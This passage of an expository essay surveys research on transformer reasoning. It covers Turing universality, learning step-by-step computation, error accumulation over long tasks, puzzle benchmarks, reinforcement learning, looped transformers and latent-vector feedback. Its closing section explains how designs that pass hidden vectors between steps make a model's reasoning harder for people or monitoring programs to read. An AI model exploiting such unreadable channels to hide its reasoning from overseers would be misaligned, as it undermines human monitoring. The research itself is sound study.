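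Very simple systems can be universal, though. The machine that Schuurmans and colleagues simulated has at most 30 rules, one for each pair of state and symbol. Conway's Game of Life is also universal, and its rule can be stated in a sentence or two. A person could have done Gemini's part by looking up each pair of symbols in a printed table of 2,027 rows and copying the result to the end of the string, without any idea of what the machine was computing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can follow a long list of simple rules, but it didn't use most of Gemini's abilities.

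No physical computer is a true Turing machine, because none has unlimited memory, but laptops can still run programs. Finite context alone therefore isn't a strong objection to language models. But a model that simulates a Turing machine by recording each change uses up memory much faster than a laptop, because it adds a token at every step, while a laptop overwrites what it no longer needs. A context of a million tokens is full after a million steps, which an ordinary processor completes in about a millisecond. Software can move older text into files and bring it back when needed, but then part of the memory lies outside the model, as it does in the Lag system.

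The amount of computation required is the more serious practical problem. Kimi K3 does about 208 billion operations per token, and in the simulation those operations carry out a single step of a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be intractable in practice.

However, nobody would use a language model this way, and one pass can do far more than one step of a Turing machine. A theorem by Li and colleagues describes the loop better. If a network's width can grow polynomially with the input and its numbers have logarithmic precision, then writing T tokens gives the network the power of a circuit with T + 1 gates, each of which can be an entire TC0 circuit. A Turing machine may need thousands of steps to multiply two long numbers, but a suitable transformer could do it in one pass and use its written tokens for the steps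 that have to happen in sequence. We can therefore infer little from the simulations' inefficiency about how many tokens a well-trained model would need.

The most important gap between universality and intelligence is that a universal machine needs a program. In the theorems, researchers construct weights that contain the program, and in the Gemini experiment the program is in the prompt and the starting string. Under our working definition, general intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks for which nobody has supplied a program.

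A program can search for other programs, so a universal model could in principle try every program in order of length until one solved the task, much as Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses all of them. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits alone, and most useful programs are far longer, so there are too many to try one by one. For language models, training has to supply either the programs or an efficient way of finding them.

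## Can models learn long computations and carry them out reliably?

A model can learn a program from training text that shows the program's steps. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved this for a linear predictor, a model much simpler than a transformer. It scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the earlier tokens and writes the token with the highest score. For every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which such a predictor learns to approximate the function.

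### When the text shows the steps

A single weighted sum of two binary digits, x and y, can't determine whether exactly one of them is 1. A model can do this with one weighted sum per step if it writes an intermediate token, z, before the answer. It sets z to 1 if x + y is at least 1.5, which happens only when both digits are 1, and to 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if x + y − 2z is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For the digits 1 and 1, z is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. For 1 and 0, z is 0 and the second sum is 1, so the answer is 1.

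Here z acts as one threshold gate. Circuits again take one token per gate, and any Turing machine's computation fits into a circuit whose size is polynomial in the machine's running time. The predictor can also learn these circuits efficiently. The training text gives the correct value of every gate, so the predictor can learn each gate separately, and finding one linear rule from examples is easy. A 1,000-token chain fails at most 1% of the time if each token's rule fails at most once in 100,000 cases.

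The theorem assumes that the training data contains all the steps. Malach's proof uses texts generated by a model that already carries out the computation, so the learner copies an existing program. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method could learn all these functions from only inputs and final answers. Malach concludes that if some computer program amounts to general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. By the same reasoning, whoever prepared that data would already need the program.

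He defines length complexity as the number of intermediate tokens that a type of model needs to learn a class of functions. His example is a harder version of parity, in which each text has 100 digits followed by a digit that shows whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of positions, and methods like gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, need on the order of that many steps to find the right one. The problem becomes much easier if the text also shows intermediate results, and the number of intermediate tokens a linear predictor needs is only proportional to the logarithm of the number of digits.

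A more powerful predictor can compute more per token and so use a shorter chain, but the shorter chain can be harder to learn. Suppose each intermediate token gives the parity of two earlier digits or results. Covering 100 digits takes up to 99 tokens, and to learn the first one, the model has to find the right pair among 4,950. If each token combines five digits or results instead, 25 tokens are enough, but the model has to find the first group of five among about 75 million.

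Malach also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out the steps of the schoolbook method. It got 96.9% of new problems right, as did a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on similar data. A transformer with 70 million weights, trained on Malach's texts, got only 72% of the individual digits right. Training on written-out steps helps a lot, but the network's size and design still matter.

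### Problems longer than those in training

Malach's theorem fixes the length of the chain in advance. A general method should also work on problems longer than those in the training data, an ability researchers call length generalization. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on length generalization in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*.

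Their theorem is about an idealized learner that, for each length n, is given every correct prompt and chain of thought of up to n tokens. It then picks a transformer that predicts all of them perfectly, favoring simple ones. The transformers it can choose from have limited numerical precision, and their use of position depends on the distance between two tokens, up to some maximum distance. The learner succeeds if, from some n onward, the transformer it picks is also correct on texts up to a specified longer test length.

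Earlier research found that this learner generalizes on tasks that can be expressed in a small programming language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare the counts. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a finite vocabulary, C-RASP programs stay inside TC0 even when they write a chain of thought. On a problem outside TC0, the learner therefore keeps failing at some test length that depends on n, however large n becomes. The result covers the standard position encodings, including the rotary encodings common in large models.

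This is compatible with the earlier result that a few layers can track five cups through any number of swaps by writing one token per swap. Suitable weights exist, but the network has to find the right swap in the prompt at each step, and a method it learned from short lists may fail on longer ones. To simulate a Turing machine, it must also find the latest of several entries for the same tape cell.

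Kraus and colleagues add signpost tokens, unique labels that follow each symbol of the input, so that the model doesn't have to locate items by position. The chain of thought repeats a cell's label whenever it refers to that cell, and attention can match identical labels at any distance. The chain records only changes, with both the old and the new value, which saves the model from searching for the latest entry. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its entries are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1". It has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now contains 1, and the model can work this out without knowing which entry came last.

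With both changes to the format, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. The chain grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input, so it is far shorter than the counter-machine chains of Jiang and colleagues. The theorem requires an unlimited supply of labels, but a model with a context of N tokens needs only N/2 labels. Training can start the numbering at a random label each time, so the model sees every label even if its training texts are short.

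The team tested these ideas on transformers with 25 million weights, trained on sequences of up to 30 tokens. Models that used an ordinary chain of thought for parity failed on longer inputs. In the improved format, the model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. The last token is the answer. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", so the answer is "odd". The model only has to compare two counts, and it generalized to twice the training length. On the five-cup task, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further.

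Signposts also helped three existing open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B, when the researchers put numbered examples in the prompt. Still, ordinary training differs from the idealized learner, and the theorem doesn't establish how long a problem must be before learning fails. Labeling cups is simple, but it is often unclear how to apply the remedy to other problems. A legal argument, for example, has no obvious list of cells whose values change.

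### A small error at every step

A model that has learned the right method can still make mistakes applying it. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, mentioned earlier for a 200-token answer, becomes much more serious for long computations. If each step is right with probability p and a single error spoils the result, a computation of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 1,000-step computation succeeds 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step computation succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Lawsen notes in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that Nouha Dziri and colleagues used this kind of argument in *Faith and Fate* (2023) as evidence of a fundamental limit on language models.

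The same formula also has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for H, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a one-in-two chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. An improvement that is barely visible on a test of single steps can therefore let a model do tasks ten times as long.

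Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent steps and no corrections. If a model corrects 99 out of every 100 errors, its effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and it completes 10,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time. If errors make further errors more likely, the model would do worse than the formula predicts.

### Puzzles that get longer

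The best-known experiment on long chains of reasoning comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers (Checker Jumping), getting pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together (River Crossing), and rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocks World).

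The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all of which write long chains of thought. Their accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

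Lawsen published a rebuttal within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest objection was that River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, so the models had failed impossible puzzles. It also argued that models cut long lists of moves short on purpose. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

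A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) dropped the impossible cases and replied to the other criticisms. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Illegal moves this early can't be explained simply by models cutting their answers short. The failures also occurred when the models always picked the most probable token, so unlucky sampling was not the main cause. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) re-examined the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing because they had become the most discussed of the four puzzles.

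The sudden collapse is partly an effect of measuring difficulty in disks. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate produces a steep drop. If a model gets 99% of its moves right, the formula predicts:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

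DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks, which is roughly what we would expect from a constant error rate. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten, or why it got only about four moves into an 11-move solution in River Crossing. *The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that large versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. This supports the worry that what a model can do depends on which solutions its training text contains.

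### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues argued that the puzzle results did not separate planning a solution from executing it, so they designed a task that requires only execution. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best model with up to 32 billion weights had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect after an error-free history,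 but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

This behavior makes sense for a system trained on prediction. Text that already contains many arithmetic errors probably continues with more of them, so a better predictor should give further errors a higher probability, which makes its calculations in such text less reliable.

Models trained to reason in writing did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The models may also have stayed accurate because each turn's reasoning started fresh, since their earlier reasoning was not in the prompt and they didn't refer to their previous answers.

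The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, no model tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, could add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though newer models have since replaced all three. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so the architecture doesn't explain the limit of six. For the same reason, GPT-5's score shows that a model can reliably carry out thousands of operations, but not that it can do thousands of steps that must happen in sequence.

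### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to correct mistakes. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position.

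For each move, a program collects answers until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote is right with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per step, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle would be only 35%. A lead of three reduces the error rate to one in a billion and raises the chance of success to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

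Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. Voting can't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, so they first checked whether errors were independent. They ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. Some moves were still harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded badly formatted or overly long answers. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, and discarding them reduced the number of repeated mistakes on the same move.

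Voting after every move is essential. If the model gets each move right with probability p, an answer covering m moves is completely right with probability pᵐ, so correct votes become rare as m grows. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, using answers of 1,000 moves takes 2.7 times as much total computation as using answers of one move, and using answers of 10,000 moves takes about 22,000 times as much. This probably explains why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers helped only slightly.

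The experiment shows that an unreliable predictor can be part of a reliable long computation. But people supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and a program of a few lines solves the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test execution rather than insight. Their method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, which is harder to ensure when nobody knows what the steps should be.

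Working one step at a time also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, describes a version in which the model sees only the current state, so earlier mistakes can't affect it through the context. But if the current state is wrong, the model has no record of earlier steps to check it against.

Practical tasks allow models to recover from mistakes, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Sinha and colleagues cite its early finding that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The length was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested on puzzles, and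 METR's May 2026 estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Hours of human work can't be converted into a number of dependent steps, but a model that couldn't recover from its mistakes would be unlikely to finish such tasks.

### Finding steps that nobody wrote down

In Malach's theorem and the million-move experiment, the steps come from people or from an existing program. Ordinary text often leaves out such steps. For example, a published proof seldom includes failed attempts. Reinforcement learning lets a model find useful steps by trial and error.

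In a common version, the model writes many chains of thought for a problem whose answer a program can check. Each chain i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to increase this sum, where r̄ is the average reward:

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ln p(chainᵢ)

The log probability of a chain is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, which also appears in the cross-entropy loss. If four of 64 chains are right, the average reward is 0.0625. Subtracting this average from each chain's reward gives correct chains a weight of about 0.94 and wrong ones about −0.06, so training makes the tokens in the correct chains more probable.

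With reinforcement learning, nobody has to specify which steps were useful. If chains of reasoning that check a result or abandon a failing approach succeed more often, the model will write more chains like them. It also practices continuing its own text, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues trace this use of reinforcement learning in language models to a 2015 proposal by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues.

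Reinforcement learning can improve a model only if some of its attempts earn a reward. If only one chain in a billion reaches the right answer, 64 attempts will almost certainly earn no reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training a model to predict human text first makes reinforcement learning practical because it gives the model a reasonable chance of writing a chain that works.

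### New abilities or better odds?

If the model must already succeed occasionally, reinforcement learning may only make it use abilities it already had. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 60%. Given 64 attempts, the original model would still succeed 96% of the time, and the new one practically always.

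According to Shojaee and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, models without the extra training did about as well as reasoning models. This suggests that the training had mainly selected solutions the models could already produce. Shojaee and colleagues' own comparisons were more mixed. With the same total number of tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did about equally well with and without reasoning on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. The reasoning versions had a small advantage on the 2024 AIME competition and a larger one on the 2025 competition. They also did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but neither kind could solve the hardest puzzles.

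The AIME results are difficult to interpret. Reasoning may help more with harder problems, but the 2025 problems were probably not harder than the 2024 ones, since people did better on them. The models may instead have seen more of the 2024 problems in training, which would help the versions without reasoning keep up on that year's competition. When k is high, a model can also get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer.

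For long computations, whether training adds new abilities or selects existing ones matters less than it seems. A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 2,000 steps without an error about once in 540 million attempts. By the pass@k standard, with a large enough k, the model can already do the computation, but it succeeds too rarely to be useful. If training reduces the error rate to 0.01%, the same computation succeeds 82% of the time. Training can also proceed in stages, since a model that has become reliable on short problems will sometimes solve longer ones and can then learn from those solutions. Pass@k results on existing tests don't show how far this process can go.

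A model trained to reach correct answers is still a next-token predictor in the sense that it produces one token at a time, so the theorems about single passes and chains of thought still apply. But its probabilities no longer estimate how a human writer would continue, because training has shifted them toward whatever leads to a correct answer. This shift may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models resist the influence of earlier errors. If so, calculating reliably depends on the model becoming less accurate at predicting human text, although it needed to train on that prediction to learn most of what it uses to calculate.

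## Can more depth be built into the network?

A chain of thought gains depth by sending one token at a time back to the bottom of the network. Designers can instead build a loop into the network, either by running some of the layers several times before the model emits a token or by feeding the top layer's whole output vector into the next pass along with the token.

### Running the same layers again

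A looped transformer has three blocks of layers. The first runs once on the embedded text. The second runs repeatedly, and each round after the first takes the previous round's output vectors, one per position, as its input. The third runs once and produces the prediction. With two layers in the first block, four in the second and two in the third, a network that runs the second block eight times passes the data through 2 + 4 · 8 + 2 = 36 layers but stores weights for only eight. Each round still takes as much computation as four new layers would.

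Reusing weights suits tasks that repeat one operation. A network that tracks five cups by merging neighboring rearrangements applies the same rule in every round. The looped construction mentioned earlier has eight layers per round and nine more at the end, so 17 sets of weights are enough for any number of swaps. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, or 89 layers in all, and a list of a million takes 20 rounds, or 169 layers. The eight-layer network that improved on two-hop questions when its upper and lower halves shared weights was in effect a loop of two rounds.

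### Blank tokens add room, loops add depth

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied such networks when the loop runs about (log n)^d times on an input of n tokens, where d is a fixed whole number. They also appended blank tokens, whose number can grow polynomially with n. They proved that these transformers recognize exactly the problems in TC^d. This class has the same gates and polynomial size as TC0, but its circuits can have a depth proportional to (log n)^d. For 1,024 tokens, d = 1 allows on the order of ten rounds of the loop and d = 2 on the order of 100. With d = 0, the number of rounds is constant and the class is TC0.

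The blank tokens, or padding, give the network room to work in parallel. To check whether any symbol occurs twice in a text of 100 symbols, the network can use 10,000 blanks, one for each pair of positions. At the blank for positions 3 and 17, it looks up both symbols and records whether they match. A later layer then checks these records to see whether any two different positions match. Merrill and Sabharwal show that this method works for every formula built from such comparisons, including formulas that are true when most pairs meet a condition. A formula with k variables needs n^k blanks, and each level of nesting takes one layer. Logicians had already shown that these formulas describe exactly the problems in TC0, so padding lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve all of them.

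Padding can't take the network beyond TC0, however, because the blanks all go through the same few layers at the same time. London and Kanade (2025) make the same distinction between parallel width and serial steps in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. They proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that padded transformers using constant-precision numbers can always solve more problems with some larger number of layers. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with padding but appeared unable to learn it without. That fits the finding that rows of dots help some language models that already have enough layers.

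Looping supplies the missing depth. Evaluating a circuit described in the input is one of the hardest problems in TC^d, meaning that a program with very little memory can translate any other problem in the class into it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a padded transformer can do this translation in about log n rounds of looping, by deciding whether a path links two points in a graph. More rounds then let it evaluate deeper circuits. Conversely, a looped network can be unrolled into a circuit, with each round adding a constant depth.

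In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) extended the original proof from averaging attention to softmax attention. They found that vector width makes no difference once each position has enough bits to record where it is, but that precision does matter. If each number has a constant number of bits, the class is AC^d, which lacks majority gates. Even then, about log n rounds are enough to track five cups at any length, since AC^1 contains NC^1.

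However, no fixed d is enough for problems such as Horn-clause satisfiability, in which each conclusion may depend on the previous one, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm. A loop that runs a polynomial number of times can solve such problems, but the answer is available only after every round has finished.

### What trained loops have gained

These theorems describe what suitable weights could do, and the evidence from trained language models is much weaker. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a recurrent-depth language model that can run more rounds when given more computing time. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, reports that Lu and colleagues later analyzed this model and found only marginal gains from extra rounds and limited evidence that the rounds contained a chain of reasoning a person could interpret.

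*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models. Looped models like these should in principle do better when they run more rounds, but *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling behavior of current looped models as unreliable. A loop that has learned to settle on a stable prediction after a few rounds gains little from extra rounds, even though the same architecture could use them for new steps.

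Networks trained on a single algorithmic task can make good use of loops. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, trained looped transformers and transformers that write out steps on four tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with 4 loops | With 8 loops | With 32 written steps | With 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
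| Graph connectivity | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

On the rearrangements, accuracy jumped from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six. Models that wrote out their steps made the same jump between 16 and 32 steps. On the other tasks too, a few loops did about as well as dozens of written steps. The researchers trained the step-writing models on worked solutions and, on some tasks, gave the looped models progressively harder problems, so the table shows what each design can learn under favorable training.

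### Loops compared with written steps

Xu and Sato explain the difference by drawing a computation as a graph, with a point for each operation and arrows carrying its result to later operations. A written chain computes one point per token, so its length is proportional to the number of points. A loop can compute all the points at the same level in one round, so the number of rounds is proportional to the graph's depth. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, as in the earlier example, takes 1,023 written sums or ten rounds. If each operation depends on the previous one, each level has only one point, and a loop needs as many rounds as a written chain needs tokens.

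They also proved that, under standard assumptions, (log n)^k loops solve strictly more problems than (log n)^k written tokens, for any positive whole number k. For k = 2, the written chain consists of about log n blocks of log n tokens each. Each block adds only constant depth, as explained earlier, so the whole chain adds a depth of only about log n, while the loops add the full (log n)². In the proof, the network's width can grow with the problem, and the network can be different for each input length.

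Counting rounds favors loops over writing more tokens, because each loop updates every position in the text. Six loops over 64 tokens make 384 updates, while reading the 64 tokens once and then writing 32 more makes 96. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable, because hardware can update many positions at once but leaves much of its capacity idle when it produces a single token.

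Unlike loops, written steps let a model run randomized algorithms, because it samples the steps at random. For example, it can estimate how many solutions a set of conditions has by drawing random cases and averaging the results. Looping involves no randomness until the model emits a token. Xu and Sato proved that a polynomial number of written steps can approximate some counts and distributions that a polynomial number of loops can't. In their experiment on coloring graphs, the model that wrote out steps spread its answers more evenly over the valid colorings than the looped model did.

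This theorem assumes that some counting problems have fast randomized approximations but no fast deterministic ones. Many complexity theorists expect this to be false, because they think deterministic programs can replace randomized ones with only a moderate loss of speed. A designer could presumably also feed random numbers into the loop. So the advantage of sampling looks less fundamental than that of parallel work.

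### Eight chains and four slots

Another advantage of a model that writes is that its intermediate results stay in the text. Zhang compares designs by how many changeable bits they carry from one step to the next. An ordinary looped transformer keeps a vector for every position. A compressed loop keeps only a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and rereads the prompt in every round but cannot add intermediate results to it.

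In his test case, 16 cells each contain a pointer to another cell, and the network has to follow several chains of pointers at once. If cell 3 points to 9 and 9 points to 2, while cell 7 points to 1 and 1 points to 14, then two hops from cells 3 and 7 lead to 2 and 14. The network must store the current cell of every chain. Identifying one of 16 cells takes four bits, so eight chains take 32 bits. A model that writes could record each chain's current cell as a token and read it later.

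Zhang trained compressed loops with 1 to 16 slots on up to eight chains, always with 16 rounds. Every combination with fewer slots than chains failed, with accuracy averaging 4.1% overall and no more than 12.9% for any one combination. Networks that kept a vector for every cell averaged 99.9% on two, four and eight chains. Each slot had room for far more than four bits, as Zhang acknowledges, so the failures reflect how the trained networks used their slots rather than a strict limit on bits. Having enough slots didn't guarantee success, since only six of ten training runs with one slot and one chain worked.

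The theorem behind the experiment is stricter. An ordinary program can imitate a compressed loop by storing the loop's slots and a round counter, and rereading the prompt as needed. More rounds take more time but almost no extra memory. If some problems in P need more memory than any fixed power of log n, a loop whose slots fit within such a power can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, although a written chain of polynomial length can.

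An ordinary looped transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the prompt. With a 1,000-token prompt and a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers for each token, it can hold about 115 million bits. A written token carries about 17 bits, so a chain of thought would need nearly seven million tokens to hold as much. But the loop overwrites the same vectors in each round, so its memory stays the same size, while a chain of thought can add tokens until the context is full.

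The two methods can also be combined. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) constructed a network that simulates a Turing machine, running L loops for each token it writes. It writes 1/L as many tokens as the same simulation without loops and needs a context window 1/L as long. With eight loops, a chain of 10,000 tokens becomes one of 1,250. The construction assumes that the network's stored vectors are correct at the start. Zhou and Lu also conjecture that such a computation would be hard to learn through ordinary training, because the text would show only every eighth state and the loss would not directly correct the steps in between.

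### Passing a vector to the next token

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed another way to avoid writing everything down. Their method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), takes the top layer's vector at one position and uses it as the next input in place of a token. The model can do this for several steps before it returns to words. According to Xu and Sato, later theoretical work showed that a single vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once, while a token would commit the model to one. But Xu and Sato found looped transformers easier to train than Coconut, and used only looped transformers to represent latent reasoning in their experiments.

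Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the token and added the vector. If h is the top vector from the previous pass and e is the embedding of the token that the model has just chosen, the next input is:

(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry passes through. In their model, the vector has 1,536 numbers of 16 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total, while the token has fewer than 17 bits. The extra step adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

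This design lets a result from the top layer return to the bottom without having to fit into one token. It does not lengthen the longest path when the model generates text, because that path still runs through all the layers once per token.

The difficulty lies in training. An ordinary transformer learns from every position of a passage at once because no position has to wait for the top layer at the position before it. With the new connection, each position does have to wait. For a passage of 8,192 tokens and the model's 24 layers, exact training would require about 197,000 layers in sequence instead of 24. (A loop over layers avoids this problem, since all positions can go through each round together.)

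Wang and colleagues approximate the recurrence with a few parallel passes. The first pass is ordinary. For the second, the program moves every top vector one position to the right, combines it with the token there and runs all the layers again. The third does the same with the results of the second, so the three passes run 72 layers in sequence. The approximation was unstable with only one or two passes in training, but using three passes in just 3% of the training batches kept the predictions stable for at least 30 rounds of feedback.

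The model has a billion weights. The results below are for instruction-tuned models trained on 400 billion tokens, along with an ordinary model trained on a trillion. Because of the extra passes, the full-bandwidth model took 1.5 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model on the same text.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion | Ordinary, 1 trillion | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
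|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |

With the same weights, turning on the feedback raised scores on all four tests by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Before instruction tuning, it also often made the model's written reasoning shorter, as we would expect if the vector carried some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after tuning on reasoning that ordinary models had written. Nobody has yet shown that these gains persist in much larger models.

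One of their measurements suggests that the model uses the new channel only for short stretches. They took four solutions averaging 420 tokens and recomputed the stored vectors from the finished text. Three parallel passes were enough to reproduce the model's first choice for the next token in 99.88% of cases. If the vectors had carried a long calculation from token to token outside the text, three passes should have lost much of it. The model may use the channel this way because its training never used more than three passes.

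Other designs feed back more than the top vector. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each part of a layer can also use what the deeper layers computed at the previous position.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

In an ordinary transformer, any computation deeper than one pass has to go through a written token, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. The full-bandwidth model removes this guarantee. Over 1,000 tokens, a computation can run through 24,000 layers, instead of 24, without going through a token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and suggest training probes to read the vectors directly.

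How much readability a design loses depends on what the vectors contain. Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). DiffusionGemma drafts 256 tokens at once and revises the whole draft up to 48 times. Each revision starts from the current draft and a vector for every position. The vector is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is a 60-40 mixture of their embeddings.

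They used Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, opaque serial depth, which counts the longest chain of operations between states that people can read. If nobody can read the vectors, the chain runs through all 48 revisions and has up to 608,016 operations. The comparable Gemma 4 model has up to 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's figure is 28.6 times as high. If the vectors are readable, each revision starts a new chain, and the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. (DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the higher figure by about two-thirds.)

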